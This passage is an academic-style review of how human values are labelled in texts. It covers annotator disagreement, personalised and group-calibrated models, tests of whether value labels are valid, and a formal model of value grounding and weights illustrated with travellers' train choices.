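To compare two people's ratings of a post, the researchers ranked the 19 values by each person's scores and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

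| Whose ratings are compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and unadapted GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| One person and another person | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o fine-tuned on high-consensus posts | 0.294 |
| One person and the personalised model | 0.334 |

These figures all look poor, but Epstein and colleagues warn that the measure understates agreement and recommend using it only for comparisons. Most scores are zero, so a small change in one score can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two people each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.06. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers had to leave the pair out.

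The first row is also weak evidence about current systems, because far more capable models have replaced GPT-4o since its release in 2024. A better model might match the average reading more closely without fine-tuning, but people would still disagree with one another as much as before.

#### Why a model can agree with people more than they do with each other

The fine-tuned model could beat the human figure of 0.201 without any special insight because it learned to predict average ratings, which contain less random error than any one person's ratings. The researchers trained it on the 600 posts on which raters agreed most, selected from 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each. Its score of 0.294 was similar to what the average of eight or more people achieved.

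For the same reason, these correlations alone do not show that people need separate labels. If everyone shared one reading of each post and differed only through random error, a perfect prediction of that reading could correlate with individuals' labels at up to about √0.201, or 0.45, well above the personalised model's 0.334. This calculation is rough because it treats rank correlations with many ties like ordinary ones. But it means the case for personalisation depends on the increase from 0.294 to 0.334, and on whether knowledge of the individual rater produced it.

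#### The 25 calibration questions

The personalised model uses a rater's answers to 25 questions, each asking how far a given post reflects a given value. Epstein and colleagues looked for questions that divide people in as many different ways as possible. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of post and value. For each combination, the researchers subtracted the average rating from each person's rating, leaving only how far that person was above or below the average.

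They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Here, a pattern is a set of disagreements that tend to occur together. For example, people who see unusually much hedonism in one post might also see unusually much stimulation in another. If u<sub>k</sub>(q) is the weight of combination *q* in pattern *k*, the researchers chose

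question *k* = the *q* with the largest |u<sub>k</sub>(q)|.

With 51 people there can be at most 50 patterns, and the first 25 accounted for 86% of the variation, so the disagreements did not reduce to a few types of reader.

Some of the resulting questions are mundane. The post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" appears twice, once for hedonism and once for novelty. Several values never appear, including humility, which was among those raters disagreed about most.

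For each value, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) predicted the score a person would give a post, using that person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post. The researchers tested these predictions on 1,496 new posts, but the training data included the same raters' ratings of other posts. A set of 25 answers nearly identifies a person, so the forests may have learned some raters' habits from those other ratings. The predictions could be less accurate for someone who had answered only the 25 questions.

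The forests were also trained on about 3,000 posts, five times as many as the fine-tuned model. The published comparison does not include forests trained without the 25 answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the information about the rater and how much from the additional posts.

#### Who sees which value

The link between holding a value and seeing it in posts is more direct evidence that readers differ in stable ways. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such link among 19 values, but Epstein and colleagues found eight: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. None of the eight is a benevolence or universalism value. They suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, an aggregated label depends on who the annotators are, and a team that values achievement will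 find more of it in the same posts.

The researchers also measured how far each rating was from the other raters' average. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at about 1.6 points out of 6, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4. Raters had little room to disagree about personal security, however, because its average rating was only 0.2 in posts where GPT-4o had not detected it. The same average for humility was 1.3, the highest of all 19 values, although experts hardly ever found humility in the ValueEval'24 sentences. Posts where GPT-4o had detected humility scored hardly any higher, at 1.4, so the model and the raters probably used different criteria for it.

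Some raters explained their answers, and their reasons suggest that personalisation is not always the right remedy. One post reported that a magnetic storm was hitting the earth. A rater inferred care for others from the decision to share useful news. Another saw humility and a love of nature, explaining that the northern lights are "a good reminder of the beauty of earth". The first rater was judging the act of posting, while the second was judging the event described. Clearer instructions could specify which to label. In another case, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability in his gratitude, and another saw achievement in his success. Both readings are reasonable, and one set of labels could include all three values.

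### Flagging the arguments that will divide people

A system can predict disagreement without knowing anything about the reader. *Will Annotators Disagree?* describes programs that do this for the arguments in the ValueEval'23 data. One argument is that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator connected it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance, while another chose achievement and personal security. If a program flagged this argument, researchers could collect more labels, or a moderator could ask people in a debate what they mean.

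The study used labels from the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common, for the eight most frequent value categories. It counted a label as subjective if at least one of the four differed from the rest. The indirect method predicts each annotator's label and flags the argument if the predictions differ. The direct method learns from past cases which arguments divide people, without predicting each annotator's label.

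The indirect method had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36. The direct method scored 0.80 with a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The direct method plausibly works better, since small errors in four separate predictions can easily create a false disagreement or hide a real one. But the size of the gap may be misleading. The precision of random guessing equals the share of cases that are subjective, so its precision of 0.53 here suggests that about half of the test cases were subjective. The researchers balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrases, but could not do this for the indirect method. If they tested the indirect method on data with fewer subjective cases, its F1 would be lower for that reason alone.

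The definition of subjectivity also counts many labelling mistakes as subjectivity, as the researchers acknowledge. If four people read every argument the same way but each makes a mistake 5% of the time, at least one will differ on about 19% of arguments (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). A program trained on such data partly learns which arguments hurried annotators misread. Its predictions are still useful for deciding where to collect more labels, but they would be a poor reason to tell participants in a debate that their values differ.

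Which values annotators dispute seems to depend on the kind of text. Annotators of the ValueEval'23 arguments agreed more about benevolence: dependability than about any of the other seven categories, and achievement was among the most disputed. In the posts that Epstein and colleagues studied, dependability was among the most disputed values and achievement was less disputed than most. The two studies measured disagreement differently, but a designer should not assume that a value disputed in one kind of text will be disputed in another.

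### Predicting a reading from a person's other answers

Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict which values a person will see in a text from how that person labels sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, which they call the SEAT dimensions. This might work better than using age or gender, which are often poor predictors of how an individual labels texts. Their five annotators were computer science students. The researchers gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model one of the energy comments, with one student's SEAT labels for it and for similar comments, and asked which values that student would see.

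The average F1 was 0.217 with no information about the student, and adding only one of the four dimensions generally didn't help. With all four dimensions and ten comments, the average rose to 0.35, and every student's score improved. The best result was 0.444, for a student who already knew more about value theory than the others. Dobrinoiu and colleagues worry that personalised systems will serve people with "learnable" habits better, which would be unfair to those whose answers follow a less obvious pattern.

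The improvement may not come from personalisation, however. None of the 21 settings used one student's SEAT labels to predict another's values, so we can't tell whether the model learned how a particular student reads or whether anyone's labels for the emotions and topics in a comment would have helped. The method also needs the person's SEAT labels for each comment. Someone who has just labelled a comment in four ways could probably label its values as well, so the method would save little work unless a system could collect the SEAT labels in passing.

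### Calibrating to groups that share a value

A system can make predictions for groups, as a middle option between one label for everyone and one for each person. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group annotations by the values behind them. Their program predicts whether someone will support an action, consider a chatbot's reply safe or prefer one answer to another. The values explain these judgments, but the program does not predict the values themselves, so the work is only indirect evidence about value labels.

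The researchers form groups in three ways. They cluster the reasons given for each label, assign the reasons to a fixed list such as Schwartz's ten values, or use the annotators' age, ethnicity and other characteristics. With the first two methods, the same person can belong to different groups on different occasions, which avoids treating anyone as a permanent representative of one value. Each group *k* has a list of numbers v<sub>k</sub>, which the program learns and adds to the list e(x) that represents the text:

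f(x, S) = e(x) + average of v<sub>k</sub> over the groups *k* in *S*,

where *S* is the set of groups to which the annotation belongs. The same text can therefore lead to different predictions for security and for self-direction. Training also penalises the program when its average prediction for a group departs from the group's actual answers. The aim is calibration within every group: among the cases where the program gives a 70% probability of "unsafe", about 70% should receive that label, whichever group is judging.

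The table compares this program with one that learns only from majority labels and with the best alternative that also uses the groups. Each score is the fraction of pairs of cases that a program puts in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Data | Basis of the groups | Majority labels | Best alternative with groups | Parappan and Henao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism: support or oppose an action | Schwartz's ten values | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
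| Chatbot answers: which is better | Seven broad values | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Chatbot conversations: safe or unsafe | Annotators' characteristics | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Generated images: safe or unsafe | Annotators' characteristics | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Most of the gain over majority labels comes from using groups at all. The new method adds 0.01 to 0.03 and improves calibration. When the researchers randomly assigned annotations from the chatbot conversations to groups, the score dropped from 0.76 to 0.68, so the real groups contain useful information.

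The largest gain, on ValuePrism, is weak evidence about human disagreement because GPT-4 wrote the entries. A conflict between two entries means only that one model listed two opposing considerations. The safety ratings are better evidence because they came from people. Parappan and Henao report that dividing the raters of the chatbot conversations by gender removed only 2% of their disagreement, while dividing them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education together removed 51%. Part of the 51% results simply from making the groups so small. The five characteristics allow 120 combinations, but each conversation had about 60 raters, so many combinations must have contained one person or none, and a group of one has no internal disagreement.

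Someone also has to tell the program which value perspective to take before it can make a prediction. Parappan and Henao suggest that users could select a value, give a reason in their own words or, where it is ethical, supply personal characteristics. This works for someone who wants to know how a post looks from the standpoint of tradition, but it leaves open which standpoint a system should take when nobody has chosen one.

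### What a personal label leaves undecided

Suppose these technical problems were solved and a program could predict exactly which values each person will see in a post. A feed that ranks posts for Ann alone should then use her own reading, at least if she had asked for more humility and meant humility as she understands it. Epstein and colleagues have this use in mind, though they worry that it could create filter bubbles or help advertisers target people through their values.

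A public library that wants to show posts expressing humility on a lobby screen has a harder decision. Ann and two others would rate the post 5, and Bob and two others would rate it 0. A majority vote would be tied. A rule that requires an average of at least 3 would exclude the post, while one that requires at least a third of readers to see humility would include it. The rules all use the same perfect predictions, so the library has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether it is worse to show a post that seems irrelevant to half its visitors or to omit one that the other half would value.

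Xu and Jurgens describe jury learning, which predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets a developer explicitly choose the make-up of the jury whose votes count. This is an improvement on a majority vote among whichever crowdworkers were available, but someone still has to select the jury. Xu and Jurgens therefore call pooling answers a normative choice, not a purely technical one. They add that averaging can erase minority views, while predictions for demographic groups can hide differences within a group or reproduce stereotypes about it.

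Personal readings are also weaker evidence when a label is meant to record something other than what a reader perceives. A council that wants to know whether a new traffic rule makes children safer cannot find out by predicting that Bob, or even everyone, will see safety in the proposal. If a researcher wants to know whether a newspaper appeals to tradition more often than it did ten years ago, the same readers or the same simulated jury must judge articles from both periods, because a change in the readers could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the newspaper. An agent that acts for a whole town needs at least a shared grounding for safety before it can weigh one resident's concern for safety against another's.

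Whichever method they prefer, dataset builders have good reason to publish every annotator's answers, since users can still average them but can't recover them from a published average. In 2025, *Will Annotators Disagree?* reported only one known value dataset, the ValueEval'23 arguments, that provided several people's labels for each text.

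## Do the labels measure the values they name?

A classifier can match its annotators and still fail to measure a value. Suppose annotators label every mention of a church as tradition. A classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same and score well, even if it labels a complaint about the church's parking fees as tradition.

A score also depends on whose labels serve as the standard. Milkova and Rudnev trained a classifier on GPT-4's labels for VKontakte posts. On new posts, it had an F1 of 0.71 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.53 against the majority view of three experts. For the value of power, its scores were 0.64 and 0.21. The experts are the better standard, but they could share a mistake, so we also need evidence that doesn't come from anyone's labels.

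Psychologists call a measure valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Researchers have tested the validity of value labels in four main ways.

| Test | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | People whose texts express a value more also rate it as more important | No relation, or a closer relation with a different value |
| Schwartz's circle | Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposed ones don't | The values group by subject matter or at random |
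| Behaviour | Labels predict what people do | Labels predict only what else people write about |
| Stability | A label means the same across topics, languages, cultures and months | Its accuracy or meaning changes with the setting |

### Agreement with questionnaires

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people online to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and to rate 57 items in the Schwartz Value Survey, the standard questionnaire. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together in the essays into 16 themes, such as religion, honesty and work. Some themes correlated with the survey values one would expect. For example, people who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition, and people who wrote about honesty scored higher on benevolence. But the links were weak, with a theme typically accounting for only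 1% to 4% of the variation in a survey score.

*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) started from Schwartz's ten values instead. Experts assigned candidate words to the values, and the researchers kept 1,068 that also tended to occur alongside other words for the same value. A program counts how often a person uses each value's words and subtracts the rate for value words in general, so the scores reflect relative priorities. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, because the researchers assumed people talk more about what matters to them, whether they have it or lack it.

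The researchers compared these scores with survey answers from Boyd and colleagues' essay writers and from about 1,300 Facebook users. They also checked how well the dictionary reproduced each person's whole ranking of the ten values. The last row of the table comes from an earlier study they cite, in which someone close to the person did the rating.

| Source of the estimate | Correlations for single values | Match with the person's ranking | Match after removing the average ranking |
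|---|---|---|---|
| Essays about values | 0.12 to 0.31 for seven values | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Facebook updates | 0.10 to 0.16 for six values | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Someone close to the person | – | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The last column is the most informative. People tend to rank values similarly, so guessing the average ranking every time would look fairly accurate. Once the researchers removed that average, Facebook updates revealed very little about an individual's values.

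The use of power, security and conformity words did not correlate significantly with survey scores for the same values in either group. People who used many power or security words tended to rate self-direction highly, and benevolence words in the essays were more closely related to conformity scores than to benevolence scores. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains this, because people are expected to write warmly about their friends and not to write about wanting power. If so, a warm post is partly a sign that its writer follows convention.

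Random variation in what people write probably doesn't explain results this low. The researchers compared the same bloggers' scores in two successive years and found an average correlation of 0.32. A measure that noisy could still correlate with a perfect questionnaire at up to about √0.32, or 0.57. This limit is a rough estimate because it comes from blogs, but the correlations in the table are much lower.

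The questionnaire may be partly at fault. Boyd and colleagues describe a participant who wrote about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive, and used words about work at more than four times the average rate. Their survey score for achievement was 0.03, almost exactly their own average across all items. A fixed list can miss what people would say if asked openly. But that doesn't explain why the dictionary's power words were related to self-direction, since both the dictionary and the survey use Schwartz's list.

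Milkova and Rudnev made the comparison for a whole country, Russia. In both Russian posts and Russian surveys, benevolence and self-direction were among the most common values, and power and conformity were among the least common. But posts often expressed stimulation and seldom security, while survey respondents ranked security near the top and above stimulation. The researchers point out that how often people express a value need not match how important it is to them. Their classifier may also have contributed to the difference, because it tended to find openness to change, which includes stimulation, in posts where experts saw conservation, which includes security.

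#### A language model reads 791 blogs

Language models should read better than a program that counts words. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo break blogs into short statements that each convey one attitude, such as a wish to do well in the next exam. A second model, which they fine-tuned and named ValueLlama, judged whether each statement was relevant to a value and, if so, gave it a score:

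score = P(the statement supports the value) − P(the statement opposes it)

A blogger's score for a value is the average over the statements relevant to it. ValueLlama judged relevance with 90% accuracy and direction with 91.5% accuracy on 200 questionnaire items that it had not seen in training. But those items, unlike blogs, were written to express one value clearly.

Ye and colleagues had no questionnaire answers from the bloggers, so they compared their scores with those from the Personal Values Dictionary. For the four broad groups of values, the correlations between the two methods were 0.04, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.09. They consider these low but in the expected direction, and count them as support for their method. With 791 blogs, though, a correlation must reach about 0.07 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only 0.09 is clearly above that.

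The two methods may disagree so much because they measure different things. The dictionary counts how often a value comes up, whether the writer praises or criticises it. Ye and colleagues measure how favourably a blogger treats the value when it comes up. The bloggers' average score for conformity was about −0.42, so most of what they wrote about it was hostile. A blogger who attacks conformity every week would score high on it with the dictionary and low with the language model. The two scores wouldn't show which method better reflects that person's own priorities.

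### Schwartz's circle in texts

To test for the circle, researchers usually calculate how strongly each pair of values goes together and have a program map closely related values near each other. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found both of Schwartz's broad oppositions in every collection of texts they mapped, but the groups weren't always in the right order, and in three of five collections self-enhancement was closer to conservation than to openness to change. In Ye and colleagues' map of the blogs, most values were near their neighbours in the circle, but conservation was unusually far from the other three groups.

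Milkova and Rudnev's map, based on 1.1 million posts, matched the theoretical circle closely by one measure (0.93, where 1 is a perfect match) and moderately by another (0.56). The clearest exception was universalism, which appeared among the conservation values because it often occurred in the same posts as security and tradition. For example, some posts combined a call for peace with the memory of fathers who stopped fascism. Milkova and Rudnev argue that Russia has few civic institutions that promote universalism, so people connect it with family and religion instead.

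Subject matter could produce the same pattern. The researchers deliberately included both political and personal posts. Political posts tend to mention leaders, defence, history and peace, so power, security, tradition and universalism would correlate in such a mixture even if they were only weakly related in people's motives. Power and security had the highest correlation, 0.55. Analysing political and personal posts separately would help distinguish these explanations.

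Scharfbillig and colleagues checked whether the circle appeared in their experts' labels for news and manifestos. They divided how often two values shared a sentence by how often that would happen by chance, given each value's overall frequency. A ratio of 1 means no relation.

| Pair of values | Position on the circle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism and stimulation | Neighbours | 1.42 |
| Power and achievement | Neighbours | 0.47 |
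| Tradition and conformity | Neighbours | 0.33 |
| Tradition and hedonism | Opposite sides | 2.41 |
| Tradition and self-direction | Opposite sides | 0.73 |
| Conformity and stimulation | Opposite sides | 0.27 |

Scharfbillig and colleagues consider the overall pattern broadly consistent with the theory. That seems generous, since tradition occurred with self-direction more readily than with conformity. They attribute the high ratio for tradition and hedonism to sentences about festivals and national celebrations. The low ratios for some neighbouring values may come from the guidelines, which told annotators to favour one dominant value. If a sentence could be about either tradition or conformity, an annotator would usually choose one, so the similarity of the two values would make them seem incompatible.

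The circle is therefore a weak test of text labels, especially because a text can easily appeal to opposed values. A language model may also reproduce the circle because it has already learned the theory. When Ye and colleagues applied ValueLlama to chatbots' answers, it recovered the expected relations between values better than questionnaires did. They suggested this was partly because ValueLlama had learned how values correlate and drew on those correlations.

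### Predicting behaviour

Boyd and colleagues also asked their participants to write about everything they had done in the past week. Software found 27 themes in these essays, such as chores, caring for family and meeting friends. Counting only correlations of at least 0.1, the themes from the essays on values were correlated with 14 of these themes, and the survey scores with 6. With 767 people, chance would produce only two or three correlations that large among the 432 pairs of value and behaviour themes.

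This is the best evidence here that language can reveal something about values that a questionnaire misses, but the comparison favours language. A parent is likely to mention children in both essays, and a churchgoer to mention religion in both, so people's habitual topics could produce many of the links, an advantage that survey scores lack. The participants' answers to separate questions about their recent behaviour closely matched their essays, which makes the descriptions more credible, though the same people provided both.

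When the researchers repeated the analysis on the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, they found that behaviour themes had many more links with value words than with survey scores. They had removed words that appeared in both the value themes and the behaviour themes, but both measures still came from the same updates. "Worship" can predict "heaven" even if neither word is evidence of how the person behaves.

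Another test is whether the labels help predict disagreement between people. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer et al., 2023) used classifiers to build a value profile for each participant from their comments, then checked whether people with different profiles disagreed more. They did so only in specific cases, although adding value information improved predictions of disagreement. The test is demanding because people who share values often disagree about facts. A success could also be misleading, since earlier comments may reveal which side someone is on as well as what they value.

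Some researchers have instead checked whether scores differ between groups as expected. In Ye and colleagues' study, men scored slightly higher than women on values such as power and achievement and slightly lower on benevolence and universalism, as in surveys. The differences were between 0.03 and 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ye and colleagues call this predictive validity, but they compared the scores with gender rather than behaviour, and the differences may exist only because men and women blogged about different subjects.

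Scharfbillig and colleagues report that a classifier trained on their dataset found the most universalism: nature in the manifestos of ecological parties and the most tradition in those of conservative ones. A program that only recognised environmental topics would also have picked out the ecological parties. A stronger test would compare the labels with records of what the writers did, such as the purchases, location data or event attendance that Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest.

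### Changing the date, topic or language

Schwartz's values are supposed to be fairly stable, so a person's scores shouldn't change much from one year to the next. The dictionary's scores for 1,235 people who blogged in both 2003 and 2004 had an average correlation of 0.32 between the two years. The correlation was 0.63 for tradition but only 0.16 for power. Tradition scores may be more stable because religious people keep writing about religion.

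Ye and colleagues report greater stability, with 86.6% of individual statements matching the direction of the blogger's overall score. But most bloggers wrote favourably about most values. The average score for achievement, for instance, was about 0.74. If every statement scored either +1 or −1, that average would mean 87% were favourable. About 87% would then match a favourable overall score, whoever had written them. The 86.6% agreement is therefore evidence that bloggers usually endorse achievement, but not that the method can tell one blogger from another.

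The most direct evidence on changes of topic comes from *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio et al., 2022), which trained classifiers on some of the seven subjects in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and tested them on others. The classifiers could apply some of what they had learned to a new subject, but further training on that subject could make them worse at the old ones. The drop in ValueEval'23 scores on newspaper arguments also suggests that classifiers have difficulty with new subjects.

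In a later paper, *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023), Liscio and colleagues compared the words that classifiers associated with each moral label in different subjects. The classifiers associated subversion with words like "mob" and "overthrow" in tweets about All Lives Matter, and with "encourage" and "defiance" in tweets about Black Lives Matter. The same label covers a threat in one debate and something closer to courage in the other, so an analyst who compared the number of subversion labels in the two movements would be counting different things.

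The word "freedom" causes a similar problem. In surveys from democratic countries, self-direction is associated with the political left, though not consistently. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found more self-direction words in Democratic-leaning blogs than in Republican-leaning ones, as expected. But in American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, the Republicans used more. The researchers suggest that "freedom" and "liberty" in these manifestos often defend an existing arrangement, such as gun ownership, and so serve conservation values. A dictionary that assigns each word to one value can't distinguish this use from one that expresses self-direction.

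Differences in labelling between languages are harder to assess because the texts differ too. Scharfbillig and colleagues translated the labelled passages into English, looked for similar ones with different labels, and had the language teams discuss them. One group included a Greek passage about Erdogan's closeness to Putin, labelled power: dominance, and a German passage about a wish to bring Putin and Zelensky together, labelled universalism: tolerance. These labels are easy to defend because both passages mention Putin but describe different aims. The review helped the teams apply the theory more consistently, but it did not measure how often they would label the same text differently. That could be measured by having every team label translations of the same articles.

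### What a label may pick up instead

Many of these results could come from words that indicate a text's topic rather than its values. Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023), in *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, criticise earlier studies for treating the subject of a text as a value. Ye and colleagues give an example in which a schoolchild finds money, hands it to a police officer and later mentions a classmate's goal of becoming a pilot. The dictionary counts "money" towards power and "goal" towards self-direction, although the child handed the money in and the goal was the classmate's. The language model labels the child's honesty as benevolence.

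A better classifier can avoid such obvious mistakes and still rely on a text's topic rather than the values it expresses. Researchers could check for this by testing the classifier on texts that share a topic but express different values, such as arguments for and against a curfew. If it labels them all "security: societal", including the ones that object only to the loss of liberty, it is probably responding to the topic.

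*People also express values they don't hold*, even when they aren't trying to persuade anyone. Milkova and colleagues note that social media users rely heavily on stock phrases, so a birthday post may reflect what people usually write on birthdays more than what its author cares about. Even explicit talk of values can serve another purpose. *How to do things with a keyword* (2026), a study of how people use the word "values" on Twitter, found that users praised standing by one's values whatever those values were, and that calling a position a matter of values helped protect it from criticism.

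The opposite problem is that people may not mention values they take for granted. Someone who has always felt safe may value security highly and never mention it, while someone whose street has just flooded may write mostly about that. In Scharfbillig and colleagues' dataset, security was the only basic value that texts described as constrained more often than attained, which fits the idea that people talk about security when it is under threat. The number of security labels could therefore rise during a crisis even if nobody's priorities had changed.

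People may also keep quiet about their views because expressing them is dangerous. Milkova and Rudnev collected their posts only from public accounts between 2022 and 2025, when Russian authorities were prosecuting people for what they wrote online. Some users had probably made their accounts private or left. If people with certain views are more likely to stop posting publicly, their values will seem rarer than they are, however accurate the classifier is.

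Finally, *language models interpret some texts differently from experts*. Of the posts that experts placed under conservation, GPT-4 put 9.9% under openness to change and under none of the groups the experts had chosen. For self-transcendence, the figure was 10%. Such mistakes between other groups were mostly much rarer. The experts read posts about exhaustion and endurance, such as one about a woman who "smiles to keep from crying", as attempts to hold on to security, while GPT-4 seemed to interpret them as personal growth. The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels tended to make the same mistake, and did so more often for conservation, at 16%.

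*Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) compared several language models and found that they interpreted values differently in the same kind of post. Repeatedly analysing a model's errors and revising its prompt brought its labels closer to the experts'. This is worth doing, but closer agreement doesn't ensure that the labels are correct, because the experts may themselves misjudge what a writer cares about.

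Human readers can be biased too. Epstein and colleagues found that raters tended to see their own values in posts, but Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between annotators' values and the labels they assigned. Annotator training may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different texts and methods.

### Labels of what a text expresses

One reply to the poor results with questionnaires is that a label need not describe the writer. Scharfbillig and colleagues say their labels cover what a text expresses, not the intentions behind it. Ponizovskiy and colleagues likewise recommend treating references to values as a separate indicator that complements questionnaires but does not replace them.

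This reply is convincing for some uses. A political scientist who wants to know which values parties appeal to doesn't need to know what the manifesto writers privately believe. Someone designing a feed to show more posts that express benevolence doesn't need to know whether the people who wrote them are kind. Checking which values a chatbot's answers promote is also useful whether or not the chatbot has values of its own, because the answers will affect readers either way.

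These uses depend more on whether readers recognise the value in the text and whether the label means the same in every group of texts being compared. The author's behaviour and the correlation between the text and the author's questionnaire answers matter little. A label that tracks topics rather than values will still mislead the political scientist, and a language model biased towards openness to change will still distort the feed.

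The reply doesn't help anyone who wants to learn a person's priorities. If an agent inferred from someone's posts that she ranks self-direction above security and chose her insurance policy on that basis, it would be relying on a link between posts and priorities that the questionnaire results don't support. The reply also doesn't justify claims about what a population values, unless researchers can show that people who post resemble those who don't and that the topics they post about reflect what they care about.

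It also weakens the case for using Schwartz's theory, because the evidence for his circle comes from questionnaires. Researchers who say that their labels describe only texts can still use his list as a convenient set of categories, but they need separate evidence that it suits texts. The ratios for tradition, conformity and hedonism suggest that the categories fit texts only loosely.

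## How does a value label become something an agent can act on, and must its meaning be shared?

To choose a train for someone, an agent needs to know what values such as comfort mean in that context (the grounding) and how the person prioritizes them (the value system). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues offer a formal model that separates the two. They assume that nearly everyone in a society shares the grounding, but that value systems differ from person to person.

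### One ranking of options for each value

In the model, each value on the list has its own ranking of the options, from worst to best at serving that value, with ties allowed. The grounding is the full set of these rankings. An alignment function A<sub>v</sub> expresses the ranking for value *v* in numbers, so that A<sub>v</sub>(e) ≥ A<sub>v</sub>(e′) exactly when option *e* serves *v* at least as well as option *e′*.

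A person's value system takes the form of weights w<sub>v</sub>, one for each value, which cannot be negative and which add up to 1. (Strictly, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the value system as the overall ranking of options that results, and use the weights to represent it.) The value system function combines the weights with the grounding into one score per option:

score(e) = Σ<sub>v</sub> w<sub>v</sub> · A<sub>v</sub>(e)

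In a hypothetical example, Ann and Bob choose between two trains. The express doesn't require changing trains but leaves only every two hours. The regional service requires one change and leaves every half-hour.

| | Time | Cost | Comfort | Ann's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Regional service | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Ann's weights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | | |
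| Bob's weights | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | | |

Ann's score for the express is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.77. She and Bob agree on which train is faster, cheaper and more comfortable, so they share a grounding. They choose different trains only because they weigh the three values differently.

A value's weight means little unless we know the scale on which the value is scored. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency. If we measure time in units half as long,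 both efficiency scores double. With the same weights, the totals become −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver takes the city route. The driver's priorities haven't changed, so a designer who asks people for their weights must also tell them what the weights multiply.

### Learning from comparisons

Few people could say that a train deserves 0.6 for comfort, but most could say which of two trains is more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore train their program on pairwise comparisons. Some record which option serves a given value better, and others record which option a person would choose overall. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for such data, connects both kinds to scores:

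P(*e* beats *e′*) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Ann's scores of 0.77 and 0.47 give a 57% probability that she chooses the express. Multiplying every score by ten would leave her ranking the same but increase that probability to 95%. During training, the program adjusts the scores and weights to raise the probability of the comparisons people gave.

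The program also sorts people into groups that share a set of weights. It alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best reproduce that person's choices and adjusting each group's weights, and the grounding, to fit the group's members better. Occasionally it makes a random change, such as adding a group or moving some people, to avoid getting stuck with a poor solution.

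Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by two measures. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's value system reproduces, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the value systems of the two most similar groups disagree. It discourages separate groups with effectively the same value system. The program looks for a good balance of the two measures, but only among groundings that fit the value comparisons as well as possible.

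Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards would be simpler, but it can fail even when the options are ranked correctly on every value. In an example from the paper, adapted here to trains, one train is best for speed and worst for comfort, another is the reverse, and a third is in the middle on both. A traveller prefers the fast train overall, then the comfortable one, then the middle one. If the trains score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) for speed and comfort, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this order. But the middle train could also score (0.3, 0.7) without changing the speed or comfort rankings. Its total would then always fall between the other two, so no weights could put it last.

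### What 388 Swiss travellers chose

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on an existing survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each made nine choices between two train routes. The survey recorded each route's travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The table gives averages over ten runs.

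| Value systems | Largest weights | People | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Comfort 0.99 | 388 | 80.7% |
| Three | | 388 | 84.5% |
| – first group | Comfort 0.92 | about 262 | 86.5% |
| – second group | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | about 88 | 79.7% |
| – third group | Cost 0.89 | about 38 | 81.6% |

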